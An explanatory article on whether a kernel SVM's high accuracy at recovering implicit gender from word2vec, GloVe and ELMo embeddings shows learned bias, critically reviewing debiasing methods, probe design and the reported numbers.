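# Probing contextual embeddings for implicit gender with a kernel SVM: what high accuracy shows about learned bias

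## Word vectors, implicit gender and the kernel SVM

Word embeddings are vectors, or lists of numbers, that language software uses in place of words. Programs compute them from large collections of text, and words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. People write about women and men in different ways, so even words with no gender in their definitions, such as "receptionist" and "captain", can get vectors closer to those of female or male words. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, trained a classifier on some of these words and tested whether it could sort words it had not seen into female and male. Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, ran the same test on vectors from ELMo, a language model released the year before. Their classifier was right about 86% of the time, and they concluded that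 the bias "is learned". Does a classifier's accuracy on unseen words show that the model behind the vectors has learned a bias?

### Static and contextual embeddings

A static embedding is a lookup table with one fixed vector per word, whatever sentence the word appears in. The best-known programs for making these tables are word2vec and GloVe. Word2vec trains a small neural network to predict a word from the words around it, or the surrounding words from the word, and uses the numbers learned for each word as its vector. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) mainly uses a word2vec table from Google News, which has a 300-number vector for each of 3 million English words and phrases.

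They scaled every vector to length 1. The inner product of two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, then measures their similarity. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. The difference between "woman" and "man" is roughly the same as the difference between "queen" and "king", so a program can solve analogies by subtraction. The same method gave "homemaker" as the answer to "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?", an example both of the 2019 papers cite in their introductions.

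A single vector represents a word crudely when the word has several meanings. In GloVe, the nearest neighbours of "play" include "playing", "games", "players" and "football", a mixture of verbs and nouns that mostly concern sport. To address this, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) in *Deep contextualized word representations*. ELMo produces contextual embeddings, which it computes for each word from the whole sentence. For a sentence about a baseball player's spectacular play, the closest match was a sentence about another player's skill on the field. A sentence about an actress signing up for a Broadway play matched one about actors with roles in a successful play.

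*Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) describes how ELMo builds its first vector for a word from the word's characters. The model turns each character into a small vector and then applies a convolution, sliding 2,048 filters along the word, each of which responds to some short run of letters. It keeps only the strongest response from each filter. Two "highway" layers, which blend a transformed copy of their input with the input itself, and a final projection reduce the result to 512 numbers. At this stage the vector depends only on spelling, so "nurse" gets the same 512 numbers in every sentence, and even a word that never occurred in the training text gets a vector.

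These vectors then pass through two layers of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a running memory along. ELMo's LSTMs are bidirectional. One chain reads from left to right and predicts each word tₖ from the words before it, while the other reads from right to left and predicts tₖ from the words after it. Training on about 30 million sentences adjusts the model to make this sum as large as possible:

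Σₖ [ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) + log p(tₖ | tₖ₊₁, …, t_N) ]

At each LSTM layer, the model joins the vectors from the two reading directions into one. Each occurrence of a word has three vectors, one from its spelling and one from each LSTM layer, and a user can take the top one or a weighted average of all three. Peters and colleagues found that the first LSTM layer was slightly better at identifying parts of speech (97.3% accuracy against 96.8%), while the second was better at distinguishing the senses of a word.

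That formula has no term for gender. Any gender associations in ELMo's vectors are a by-product of learning to predict words, and they could improve those predictions. For example, if the training text refers to receptionists mostly as one gender, favoring the matching pronoun, "her" or "his", after "the receptionist picked up" will usually improve the prediction.

Basta and colleagues preferred ELMo to BERT, Google's contextual model from the same year, because BERT works on pieces of words and they would have had to assemble each word's vector from its pieces. With any contextual model, the experimenter must also choose which sentences to take the vectors from, because a word like "captain" has a different vector in each sentence. A static table avoids this choice because it has only one vector per word.

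### Implicit gender and the gender direction

Explicitly gendered words, such as "mother", "he", "queen" and "businesswoman", are female or male by definition. It is neither surprising nor a fault if the vector for "brother" lies closer to "man" than to "woman". Implicit gender is the gender that people associate with a word whose definition doesn't specify one. Gonen and Goldberg's examples are "receptionist", "hairdresser" and "captain". For such words, Bolukbasi and colleagues took a difference between the distances to "woman" and to "man" as a sign of bias. Closeness to "woman" alone is not suspicious, since receptionists and women are all people and the vector for "receptionist" will lie fairly close to "man" too.

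To measure that difference, they used a gender direction, which in its simplest form is the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". Single pairs of words are noisy because "man", for example, is also an exclamation and a verb, and "grandfather" can mean to exempt somebody from a new rule. So they took ten pairs, including woman and man, daughter and son, and Mary and John, and found the direction that best accounts for all ten differences (their first principal component). It explained far more of the variation than any other component, whereas for random vectors the share explained declined gradually from one component to the next.

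They also checked the pairs against the judgments of crowd workers, who listed words they considered female or male by definition and, separately, words they considered female or male by stereotype, such as "sewing" and "football". A rule that classified each word by whether its vector was closer to "she" or to "he" agreed with the workers on 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones.

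Gender is only assumed to lie along a straight line. Vargas and Cotterell (2020) tested this assumption in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* by building a non-linear version of the bias-removal method. On their benchmarks, it did no better than the linear version, though they say another non-linear method might.

The projection score of a word w is w·(he − she), with all the vectors at length 1. Suppose that vectors had two coordinates instead of 300, and that

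- he = (0.6, 0.8) and she = (−0.6, 0.8), so he − she = (1.2, 0);
- captain = (0.28, 0.96);
- receptionist = (−0.352, 0.936).

"Captain" then scores 0.28 × 1.2 + 0.96 × 0 = 0.336, and "receptionist" scores −0.352 × 1.2 = −0.42. The score is a word's similarity to "he" minus its similarity to "she", which for "captain" is 0.936 − 0.600 = 0.336. A word at (0, 1) would score zero. The 2019 experiments computed this score on static vectors to decide which words to label male and which female.

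In the example, the second coordinate does not affect the score, whatever information it may hold about a word. With 300 coordinates, the score ignores far more information. Gonen and Goldberg suspected that this ignored information still included gender associations even after debiasing, which changes the vectors to shrink a chosen measure of bias, here the projection score. To find out, they needed a test that uses the whole vector.

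### How the classifier reads a vector

Their test is a probe, a classifier that a researcher trains on a frozen model's vectors to find out whether some property can be read from them. Researchers first probed static embeddings around 2015, for grammatical and semantic properties. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) still lists linear probing, in which the classifier draws a straight boundary, among the simplest and most widely used methods of its kind. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) gives the usual interpretation of a good result: "we say that the model has learned information relevant for the property". Basta and colleagues draw the same conclusion, with "bias" in place of "information". Belinkov also warns that the score depends on the probe and both datasets as well as on the model.

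The probe in both 2019 papers was a support vector machine, or SVM, a method that Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, put into its general form. An SVM looks for the boundary between two classes that leaves the widest possible gap on either side. Only the training points at the edge of the gap, or on the wrong side of that edge, affect where the boundary runs, and these points are the support vectors. When no straight boundary will do, the SVM can draw a curved one by way of a kernel, a function that measures how alike two points are. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel is

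K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²),

where ‖x − z‖ is the distance between x and z. It equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a new word x, the SVM's answer is

f(x) = sign(Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b).

Here xᵢ is the vector of a training word and yᵢ is its label, +1 for male and −1 for female. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the offset b, and the weights of the male words must add up to the same total as those of the female words. In effect, each training word moves the prediction toward its own label, and it has more influence the nearer it lies to the new word. The scikit-learn software library's guide, *Support Vector Machines*, describes two settings that control the result, γ and C. A larger γ shortens the distance over which each training word has influence. C caps the weights, and a high C puts more emphasis on classifying every training word correctly,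 which makes the boundary more contorted.

In a toy example with invented positions, "nanny" is at (0, 1) and "hairdresser" is at (0, 0), both labelled female, while "captain" is at (2, 1) and "warrior" is at (2, 0), both labelled male. Both γ and C are 1. Because the layout is symmetrical, all four words get the same weight α, and b is 0. The SVM places each training word exactly at the edge of the gap, where the sum inside the brackets is +1 or −1, so α(1 + e⁻¹ − e⁻⁴ − e⁻⁵) = 1, or α ≈ 0.745. The test word is "receptionist", at (0.5, 1).

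| Training word | Label | Squared distance to "receptionist" | K | Vote (α × label × K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nanny | −1 | 0.25 | 0.779 | −0.580 |
| hairdresser | −1 | 1.25 | 0.287 | −0.213 |
| captain | +1 | 2.25 | 0.105 | +0.078 |
| warrior | +1 | 3.25 | 0.039 | +0.029 |

The votes add up to about −0.69. The sum is negative, so the SVM labels "receptionist" female. "Nanny" alone accounts for most of the sum.

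Nothing in the table refers to gender except the labels. The horizontal coordinate could record how often a word appears in writing about homes as against ships and battles. It could equally record how common the word is, or some habit of spelling, and the sum would still come to −0.69. A high score on new words therefore means that words with the same label tend to lie near each other, whatever the reason. ("Near" is relative to γ. With a small γ even distant training words have a say, and the vote becomes a comparison between whole groups of words.)

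The score means even that much only if the test words are new. Gonen and Goldberg trained on 1,000 words from a list of 5,000 and tested on the remaining 4,000, so no word appeared in both sets. Without this word-disjoint split, a probe can do well by memorising the labels of its training words, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* also points out. This problem is easy to overlook with contextual vectors, because "nurse" in one sentence and "nurse" in another look like separate data points, although ELMo builds both from the same five letters. With a word-disjoint split, memorising the label of "nurse" helps with "librarian" only if their vectors are similar. However, the split treats "diet" and "diets" as different words, so training on one can still help the probe label the other.

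### Three things that go by the name of bias

If words with the same label lie near each other in ELMo, whether that amounts to bias depends on which of three claims a writer means.

One claim is that the vectors carry a statistical association with gender, which anybody can check without holding a view about society. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how far 327 occupation words leaned toward either end of the gender direction, and found an average of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many such associations are harmless. "Footballer" and "football" both lean male, but when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender component from both vectors, they attributed only 2% of the words' similarity to gender. For "receptionist" and "softball" the share was 67%.

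Showing that the association is also a social stereotype requires evidence from people, because stereotypes are beliefs that people hold. Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten crowd workers in the United States rate each occupation, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the projections, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The connection is real but loose. Ratings from ten people are noisy, which would lower the correlation, but the projections from word2vec and GloVe agreed with each other much better, at 0.81. Two embeddings can evidently share a good deal that the crowd's stereotypes do not explain.

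The most consequential claim is that the association changes how a system treats people. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagined a search engine that uses embeddings to rank the web pages of computer science students. If two pages differed only in the names John and Mary, and the vectors placed computing terms closer to male names, John's page would rank higher. Gonen and Goldberg worried that résumé-screening software could learn from past decisions to favor words associated with men, and so prefer male applicants without being given anyone's gender. Both cases are plausible but hypothetical, since neither paper measured a ranking or a hiring decision.

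A model can also contain an association that has no visible effect on its answers. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) examined how several open-weight language models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download) represent a user's expertise. Gender, race and socioeconomic status shifted that representation even where the usual tests of the models' answers found no disparity between groups. When Fuentes and Mueller altered the representation directly, the models' behaviour changed. This shows that the association can affect behaviour, but not that it does so in ordinary use.

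A probe works only on vectors. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe and the model separately, so a good score doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are still cautious about what one can conclude from finding information in a network. Researchers hold broadly three views of the 2019 result. Some think that a classifier which generalises from some stereotyped words to others shows that the stereotype is in the model. Others accept only that the labels can be recovered from the vectors, and want more mundane explanations ruled out before anyone mentions stereotypes. A third group would reserve the word "bias" for differences in what a model does, which a probe score alone cannot establish.

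## The case that high accuracy shows learned bias

Gonen and Goldberg designed their test as a reply to two groups of researchers who had reduced the projection scores of word vectors and reported that the vectors were less biased. Gonen and Goldberg asked whether a classifier could still "generalize from some gendered words to others" using the vectors after debiasing.

### The two debiasing methods

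Bolukbasi and colleagues edited a finished word2vec table. Their main method, hard debiasing, subtracts from each neutral word's vector the part that lies along the gender direction, then stretches the vector back to length 1. In the two-coordinate example above, "captain" at (0.28, 0.96) and "receptionist" at (−0.352, 0.936) would both become (0, 1), and no program could tell them apart. With 300 coordinates, the two words can still differ in 299 other directions.

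The method has to leave words like "mother" alone, so somebody must decide which words are female or male by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 such words with the help of a dictionary and trained a linear SVM to find the rest, which gave 6,449 gendered words among the table's 3 million. They then equalized pairs of gendered words. For example, "grandmother" and "grandfather" get the same vector except for the gender component, so "babysit", which was much closer to "grandmother", is now equally close to both. With "she" and "he" equalized too, every neutral word has a projection score of zero.

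This worked well by their own measures. They had the program generate 150 analogies to "she is to he" and asked crowd workers to judge them. A majority of the workers considered 19% of the analogies stereotyped before debiasing and 6% afterwards. The answer to "he is to doctor as she is to what?" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, dealt with gender during training instead. They had two complaints about hard debiasing: it inherits any mistake in the list of gendered words, and it deletes gender information that is useful in fields such as medicine. Their version of GloVe, called GN-GloVe, reserves one coordinate of each vector for gender. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

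J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E

J_G is GloVe's usual objective, which fits the vectors to counts of how often words occur near each other. J_D gets smaller as female words like "waitress" and male words like "waiter" move apart in the reserved coordinate. J_E sums (v·w)² over the neutral words, where w is a word's vector without the reserved coordinate and v is the gender direction, so it is zero only if none of those words leans toward either gender. The two λs weight the extra terms, J_D and J_E. Anyone who wants vectors without gender can then drop the reserved coordinate. The average projection of occupation words fell 35%, from 0.080 to 0.052.

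### What the classifier could still recover

For each method, Gonen and Goldberg compared the debiased vectors with ordinary ones. They started with the 50,000 most frequent words and phrases, then removed those with capitals, digits or punctuation, those longer than 20 characters, and those that each debiasing team had listed as gendered by definition. That left 26,189 words for word2vec and 47,698 for GloVe. They ranked these words by their projection scores in the ordinary vectors and kept the 2,500 most male and the 2,500 most female. Because these labels also come from an embedding, the test may be circular. They trained an RBF-kernel SVM on 500 words of each gender and used it to classify the other 4,000, for which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

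They also ran some simpler checks. In one, they took the 500 most male and 500 most female words and split them into two groups with k-means clustering, which groups points by closeness, without labels. They then checked whether the groups matched the genders. In another, they counted how many of a word's nearest neighbours leaned male and correlated that count with the word's original projection score.

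| Gonen and Goldberg's measure | word2vec | After hard debiasing | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM accuracy on 4,000 unseen words | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Match between k-means groups and gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Correlation of projection score with male neighbours | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| The same, for occupations only | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

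Hard debiasing raised the SVM's errors from 70 words to 445, so it did remove some gender information. But the SVM still classified eight words in nine correctly, even though the projection score, which had supplied the labels, was now zero for every word and could not have separated them. The k-means result is in one respect more impressive, because k-means was given no gender labels and still split the words mostly by gender.

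The GN-GloVe accuracy is less surprising, so hard debiasing is the better test of Gonen and Goldberg's claim. GN-GloVe had cut the average projection by only about a third, and Gonen and Goldberg don't state whether they dropped the reserved coordinate, where Zhao and colleagues had deliberately put gender.

The SVM and clustering tests use only words from the extremes. The 5,000 words given to the SVM are 19% of the word2vec list and 10% of the GloVe list, and the experiment gives no accuracy for the many words in between. Among the examples that Gonen and Goldberg list from the clustering test, "sassy", "watercolors" and "diets" are plausible stereotypes, but "mums" and "breastfeeding" are close to being female by definition. On the male side, "rookie", "training camp", "teammates" and "knee surgery" look like the vocabulary of sports reports, which is unsurprising in embeddings trained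 on news. A sceptic would say that the SVM has partly learned to recognise sports news. Gonen and Goldberg could reply that a link between sport and men is the kind of association they had in mind.

### Why removing the direction changes so little

Gonen and Goldberg argue that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not produce it. Word2vec gave "nurse" a vector that suits the contexts "nurse" occurs in, many of which it shares with "caregiver" and "receptionist". Researchers computed the gender direction afterwards by drawing a line from "she" to "he". Removing the vectors' components along that line moves "nurse" away from "she" but leaves it about as close as before to "caregiver", "receptionist" and "teacher".

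Some arithmetic shows how little most similarities change. Write w₁ and v₁ for the components of two word vectors along the gender direction, and w′ and v′ for what is left of them. Then

w·v = w₁v₁ + w′·v′.

Hard debiasing deletes the first product and rescales the rest. The occupation words had an average component of 0.08. If two words have a similarity of 0.40 and each has a component of 0.08 on the same side, the deleted product is 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064, and the new similarity is (0.40 − 0.0064)/(1 − 0.0064) ≈ 0.396. Even if both components were 0.3, the similarity would only fall to 0.34.

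This carries over to the SVM because, for vectors of length 1, the squared distance ‖x − z‖² equals 2 − 2x·z, so the RBF kernel depends only on similarity. With γ = 1, the fall in similarity from 0.40 to 0.396 changes K from 0.301 to 0.299. Each training word influences its neighbours almost as much as it did before debiasing, so a classifier that worked on the old vectors should mostly work on the new ones. Gonen and Goldberg say that most word pairs keep their similarity "almost by definition".

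Debiasing does change some pairs a lot. The link between "receptionist" and "softball" was mostly due to gender. When occupations were ranked along a line from "football" to "softball", debiasing moved "receptionist" down the list on the softball side and moved "infielder" and "major leaguer" up. Bolukbasi and colleagues called such links between neutral words indirect bias and warned that it is hard to say how much of a similarity is due to gender. For example, "mathematician" and "geometry" both lean male, but they would be close anyway. Gonen and Goldberg acknowledged that the earlier paper had raised the problem but objected that it had not measured how much indirect bias remained.

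### The résumé classifier

This geometry can cause harm when other programs use the vectors. Suppose a company deletes names and pronouns from old résumés, then trains a program on its past hiring decisions, which favored men. Suppose also that the rejected résumés often mention "softball" and "ballet". The program learns to give lower scores to vectors near those words. A new applicant who lists "cheerleading", which appeared in none of the old résumés, loses points because its vector is nearby. Deleting names and pronouns does not prevent this, and hard debiasing would have left these vectors largely grouped together.

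The probe goes through the same steps, with "male" and "female" as labels instead of "hire" and "reject". It takes the same vectors, learns from some words and applies what it has learned to words it has not seen. Gonen and Goldberg can therefore treat it as a small-scale model of the harm as well as a measuring tool. If an SVM can generalize from 1,000 words to 4,000 others, a screening program has, in their phrase, "ample opportunities" to do the same. They thought this far more worrying than offensive analogies, which they called "party tricks". They can also answer the objection that a word vector does nothing by itself. People make embeddings for other programs to learn from, so it is fair to judge embeddings by what a program can learn from them.

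The comparison favors the argument in one way, because the probe gets a clean gender label for each of the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary. Hiring decisions depend only partly on gender, and also on skills, experience and luck, so a screening program would get a much weaker signal. The probe's accuracy therefore shows that a real program could use the gender information in the embeddings, but not how much of it the program would use.

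### Evidence from résumés and biographies

Shortly before Gonen and Goldberg wrote, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reported, citing unnamed insiders, that Amazon had trained a recruiting program on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The program marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and favored verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon made the program neutral to particular terms, but had no guarantee that it would not use other terms in the same way. The case shows that a program can pick up gender cues from biased decisions. Dastin does not mention word embeddings, though, so the case is not evidence that embeddings spread the bias from one word to another.

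Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, came closer to testing that. They took 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms and matched women with men of similar experience, education and skills. After deleting names, gendered words and hobbies, they trained classifiers to predict gender, and scored them by how often a classifier would rank a random member of one gender above a random member of the other (0.5 is chance). The score was 0.68 with word2vec vectors and 0.67 with debiased word2vec vectors, as Gonen and Goldberg would have predicted. But a simple classifier that used weighted word counts and no embedding scored 0.75, so the gender information was in the résumés themselves and could be found without an embedding. Parasurama and Sedoc add that a model's ability to tell the genders apart does harm only in combination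 with biased hiring data.

De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, trained programs to predict people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies. Even with first names and words like "she" and "his" deleted, the programs tended to identify women's occupations less reliably than men's in mostly male occupations, and the reverse in mostly female ones. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested hard debiasing on the same biographies with pronouns included. The average gap between the genders in the share of people correctly classified rose from 0.091 to 0.119. About 95% of the words in a biography are neutral, and their small gender components had been obscuring the clear gender signal from words like "she". Hard debiasing removed those components but kept the signal from the gendered words.

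When Prost and colleagues removed the gender direction from every word, including "she" and "he", and merged each gendered pair into one vector, the gap fell to 0.069. So the direction matters more than Gonen and Goldberg's description of debiasing as "mostly superficial" would suggest. Still, three quarters of the original gap remained, and a separate classifier could guess a person's gender from the program's internal vectors 66% of the time. Implicitly gendered words could explain what remained, but so could real differences in the content of the biographies, since women and men in the same occupation may specialise in different things.

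Researchers now also study hiring bias in large language models, where the bias they measure often goes in the opposite direction. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave several leading models realistic hiring tasks and found differences of up to 12% in interview rates by race or gender. Any gender bias favored women. They then located a gender direction inside the open-weight models by subtracting the average internal vector for one gender from the average for the other, and shifted the vectors to the midpoint along that direction as a model processed a résumé. They did the same for race, and the measured biases fell below 2.5%, usually below 1%.

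This result counts against the view that removing a direction only hides the bias. Karvonen and Marks edited the model making the decisions and measured those decisions, whereas Gonen and Goldberg measured what a newly trained classifier could recover. Both results can hold, because gender may remain readable from the vectors after an edit that stops it from affecting the model's decisions. The résumés Karvonen and Marks used also signalled gender mostly through names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a bias toward women in five models reading Japanese résumés, and removing the name eliminated nearly all of it. Experiments that change only the name provide little evidence about subtler cues.

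Subtler cues to gender do exist. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from identical profiles under female and male names, then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. A classifier could still tell which résumés Gemini had written for women 87.7% of the time. The best clue was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more for women. The word carries no obvious stereotype about women. Leininger and colleagues call recoverable gender a prerequisite for biased outcomes, not evidence of them.

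### What the argument has to assume

Researchers have since built debiasing methods, some of them non-linear, that target whatever a classifier can recover, so the failure of two methods from 2016 and 2018 doesn't show that debiasing is hopeless. The claim that high accuracy shows learned bias doesn't depend on that. It does depend on these premises, for static vectors and for the ELMo vectors to which Basta and colleagues applied the test:

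- **The labels record gender associations that people would recognise.** If a projection score is partly something else, the SVM may be predicting the something else. The section on where the gender labels come from tests this premise.
- **Words with the same label are close together because of gender.** They could also be close because they are similarly common, which the section on word frequency examines.
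- **The classifier isn't relying on superficial cues.** With ELMo, a word's ending or a "she" elsewhere in the sentence could give the answer away. The section on word endings and gendered words in the sentence takes this up.
- **Programs that use the vectors would pick up the same regularities.** The probe shows only that they could.

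## The ELMo experiment and its numbers

Basta and colleagues asked whether contextual embeddings contain more or less gender bias than static ones, and whether different measures of bias would agree. They adapted their measures from the two earlier papers on word2vec to work with vectors that change with the sentence. The results conflicted, and the SVM's 86% accuracy is only one of them.

### How the classifier test worked

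Basta and colleagues took the sentences for ELMo from the English half of an English-German news corpus from WMT18, a 2018 machine translation competition. It has 464,947 lines and about 10 million words. Hila Gonen gave them her own lists, 1,000 words for clustering and 5,000 for the SVM. Each run of the SVM test went like this:

1. For each listed word, pick a random sentence from the corpus that contains it.
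2. Run ELMo on the whole sentence and keep only the vector for the listed word.
3. As in Gonen and Goldberg's test, train the SVM on 1,000 of these vectors and have it label the other 4,000.

Basta and colleagues ran the experiment ten times with different sentences. Accuracy ranged from 83.33% to 88.43%, with a mean of 85.56%. They took this to show that "the bias is learned in these embeddings with high rate".

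With only one sentence per word, no word could be in both the training and test sets, but each word's vector depended heavily on which sentence was used. Basta and colleagues don't mention excluding sentences with words like "she" from this test. The SVM could have used such words as a shortcut, a possibility examined in the section on word endings and gendered words in the sentence.

The figure of 4,000 test words is probably too high. Basta and colleagues warn that the corpus may lack some of the listed words, though they don't give a number. Gonen and Goldberg's list includes some entries that would be hard to find in any ordinary text, such as "training_camp" and "knee_surgery", which are single entries in the word2vec table, written with an underscore.

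### The other measures

The simplest of the other measures is direct bias, which Bolukbasi and colleagues defined as

(1/|N|) Σ |cos(w, g)|,

where N is a set of gender-neutral words, g is the gender direction and cos(w, g) is the inner product of the two vectors after scaling both to length 1. This is the average of 0.08 that they found for occupations in word2vec.

To find a gender direction in ELMo, Basta and colleagues sampled sentences containing words such as "he" or "girl", swapped each word for its opposite-gender counterpart, and subtracted one word's ELMo vector from the other's. Since the rest of the sentence stayed the same, much of its influence should cancel out. The first principal component of these differences explained much more variance than the others, as with word2vec, but the gap was smaller. Basta and colleagues thought this might mean ELMo is less biased. That seems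 doubtful, because "he" and "she" are supposed to differ in gender, and the consistency of that difference doesn't show how ELMo represents "receptionist".

They then averaged |cos(w, g)| over sentences that mentioned an occupation, this time excluding any that contained a word like "he" or "she". The average was 0.03.

The remaining two measures, k-means clustering and the correlation between a word's projection score and the gender of its neighbours, were Gonen and Goldberg's.

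| Measure | ELMo, mean of runs (range) | word2vec | word2vec after hard debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM accuracy | 85.56% (83.33–88.43%) | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Match between k-means groups and gender | 70.1% (69.1–71.3%) | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Correlation with neighbours' gender, occupations | 0.89 (0.801–0.961) | 0.747 | 0.606 |
| Direct bias | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0, by construction |

In their abstract, Basta and colleagues call contextual embeddings "less biased than standard ones even when the latter are debiased". Only the SVM and k-means results support that. ELMo falls between the two versions of word2vec on direct bias and is the most biased of the three on the neighbour measure. In the conclusion, Basta and colleagues write more cautiously that they cannot tell from the study whether contextual embeddings increase or reduce gender bias, though the results tend towards a reduction.

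### Why the measures disagree

An embedding can have low direct bias and still give high SVM accuracy, as hard-debiased word2vec had already shown. By a rough estimate, most of the drop in direct bias from 0.08 to 0.03 could come from ELMo's larger number of coordinates. A vector pointing in a random direction in d coordinates has an average |cos| of about √(2/(πd)) with any fixed line. That is 0.046 for word2vec's 300 coordinates and 0.025 for a single LSTM layer of ELMo, which has 1,024 coordinates, 512 from each reading direction. Shrinking word2vec's 0.08 in the same proportion gives about 0.043.

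ELMo's vectors don't point in random directions. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that in almost all layers of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, the vectors for all words lie within a narrow cone, so they have a large part in common. Suppose a word's vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction. If we add the same vector to every word, with length 2 and at right angles to both this word's vector and the gender direction, this word's length becomes √5 ≈ 2.24 and its cosine falls to 0.08/2.24 ≈ 0.036. Direct bias would then fall by more than half, but an RBF-kernel SVM would perform exactly as before, because it uses only the distances between words, which haven't changed.

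Basta and colleagues attribute the drop to the fact that ELMo gives an occupation a different vector in each sentence. This could be right if the rest of the sentence takes up much of the vector and leaves a smaller share for gender, but a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less information about gender.

*Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also reports that cosine measures gave inconsistent results on contextual embeddings, and replaces those measures with a test based on BERT's own word predictions.

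The gap between the SVM and k-means has a different cause. K-means has no labels, so it splits the words along whatever differences are largest, and in ELMo those may have little to do with gender. Here is an invented example with two coordinates, one for part of speech and one for gender:

- "sassy" at (−5, −1) and "burly" at (−5, 1), both adjectives;
- "diets" at (5, −1) and "rookie" at (5, 1), both nouns.

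K-means searches for the split that minimizes the sum of squared distances from each word to its group's centre. Splitting adjectives from nouns gives a sum of 4, and splitting female from male gives 100, so k-means separates adjectives from nouns. Its groups match gender 50% of the time, no better than chance. An SVM with γ = 1 does much better on the same vectors. For a new adjective at (−5, −0.8), K is 0.96 with "sassy", 0.04 with "burly" and practically zero with the two nouns, so the SVM labels it female.

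So the k-means match of 70.1% means that gender is not the main difference among these thousand words in ELMo, whereas it nearly was in word2vec. It doesn't mean that ELMo has lost most of its gender information. The contrast with word2vec is unsurprising, since Gonen and Goldberg picked the words for being extreme on word2vec's gender direction.

The neighbour measure covers only occupations. These are nearly all nouns for people, which mostly removes a large source of variation that could keep k-means from splitting the words by gender. The remaining variation may well follow the division between, say, caring jobs and building trades. Basta and colleagues also looked for neighbours only among other occupations, whereas Gonen and Goldberg counted gendered words of any kind. The 0.89 and the 0.747 therefore measure slightly different things.

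Basta and colleagues recommend that future work on debiasing contextual embeddings focus on the SVM and neighbour measures, because these "show higher bias". But an accuracy of 86% can't meaningfully be called higher than a cosine of 0.03, because their scales are unrelated.

### Checking the comparisons with static vectors

The preprint has two errors. It swaps the word2vec accuracies, giving 88.88% for the biased version and 98.25% for the debiased version, which would mean that debiasing made gender easier to recover. It also gives the neighbour correlation for ordinary word2vec as 0.774, where Gonen and Goldberg have 0.747. Neither error changes ELMo's rank, because its accuracy is below both word2vec accuracies and its correlation is above both 0.747 and 0.774.

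The conclusion also describes ELMo's accuracy as only slightly lower than that of the static vectors. This is fair for debiased word2vec, but ELMo's error rate is about eight times that of ordinary word2vec (14.4% against 1.75%).

A more serious problem is that the test was easier for ordinary word2vec. Gonen and Goldberg made the labels from word2vec's own projection scores, so a flat boundary perpendicular to the gender direction would separate the female words from the male ones perfectly, but no boundary is guaranteed to do so in ELMo. If a word falls slightly on the male side in word2vec and on the female side in ELMo, an SVM that correctly classifies its ELMo embedding as female is marked wrong. Some of ELMo's extra errors may come from such disagreements, which would not make ELMo any less biased.

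The vectors also draw on different amounts of text. Word2vec's vector for "captain" combines every use of the word in its training text, while ELMo's comes from one sentence, which might be about a ship, an airline or a cricket team. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) describes a way to make the comparison fairer by averaging a word's contextual vectors over all the sentences in a corpus where it occurs. It also points out that the bias in BERT's vectors depends on the input text, so even averaged vectors would reflect both ELMo and the news corpus.

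For these reasons, the 12.7-point gap between ELMo and ordinary word2vec can't be used to estimate how much less biased ELMo is. The results for ELMo and debiased word2vec are too close for that comparison to be of much use either. Gonen and Goldberg report a single figure of 88.88%, from one random sample of training words, and the best of the ten ELMo runs came within half a point of it.

### The spread between runs

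The ten runs also differ from each other by more than they should. If an SVM has accuracy p and the n test words are independent, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8556 × 0.1444 / 4,000) ≈ 0.0056,

or 0.56 percentage points. The best and worst of ten such scores are on average 3.08 standard errors apart, which comes to about 1.7 points. The actual gap was 5.1 points, and chance variation among 4,000 independent test words would almost never produce one that large.

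Fewer test words might explain the gap, but the number would have to fall to about 450 for a gap of 5.1 points to be typical. It is hard to believe that a 10-million-word news corpus lacked so much of the list.

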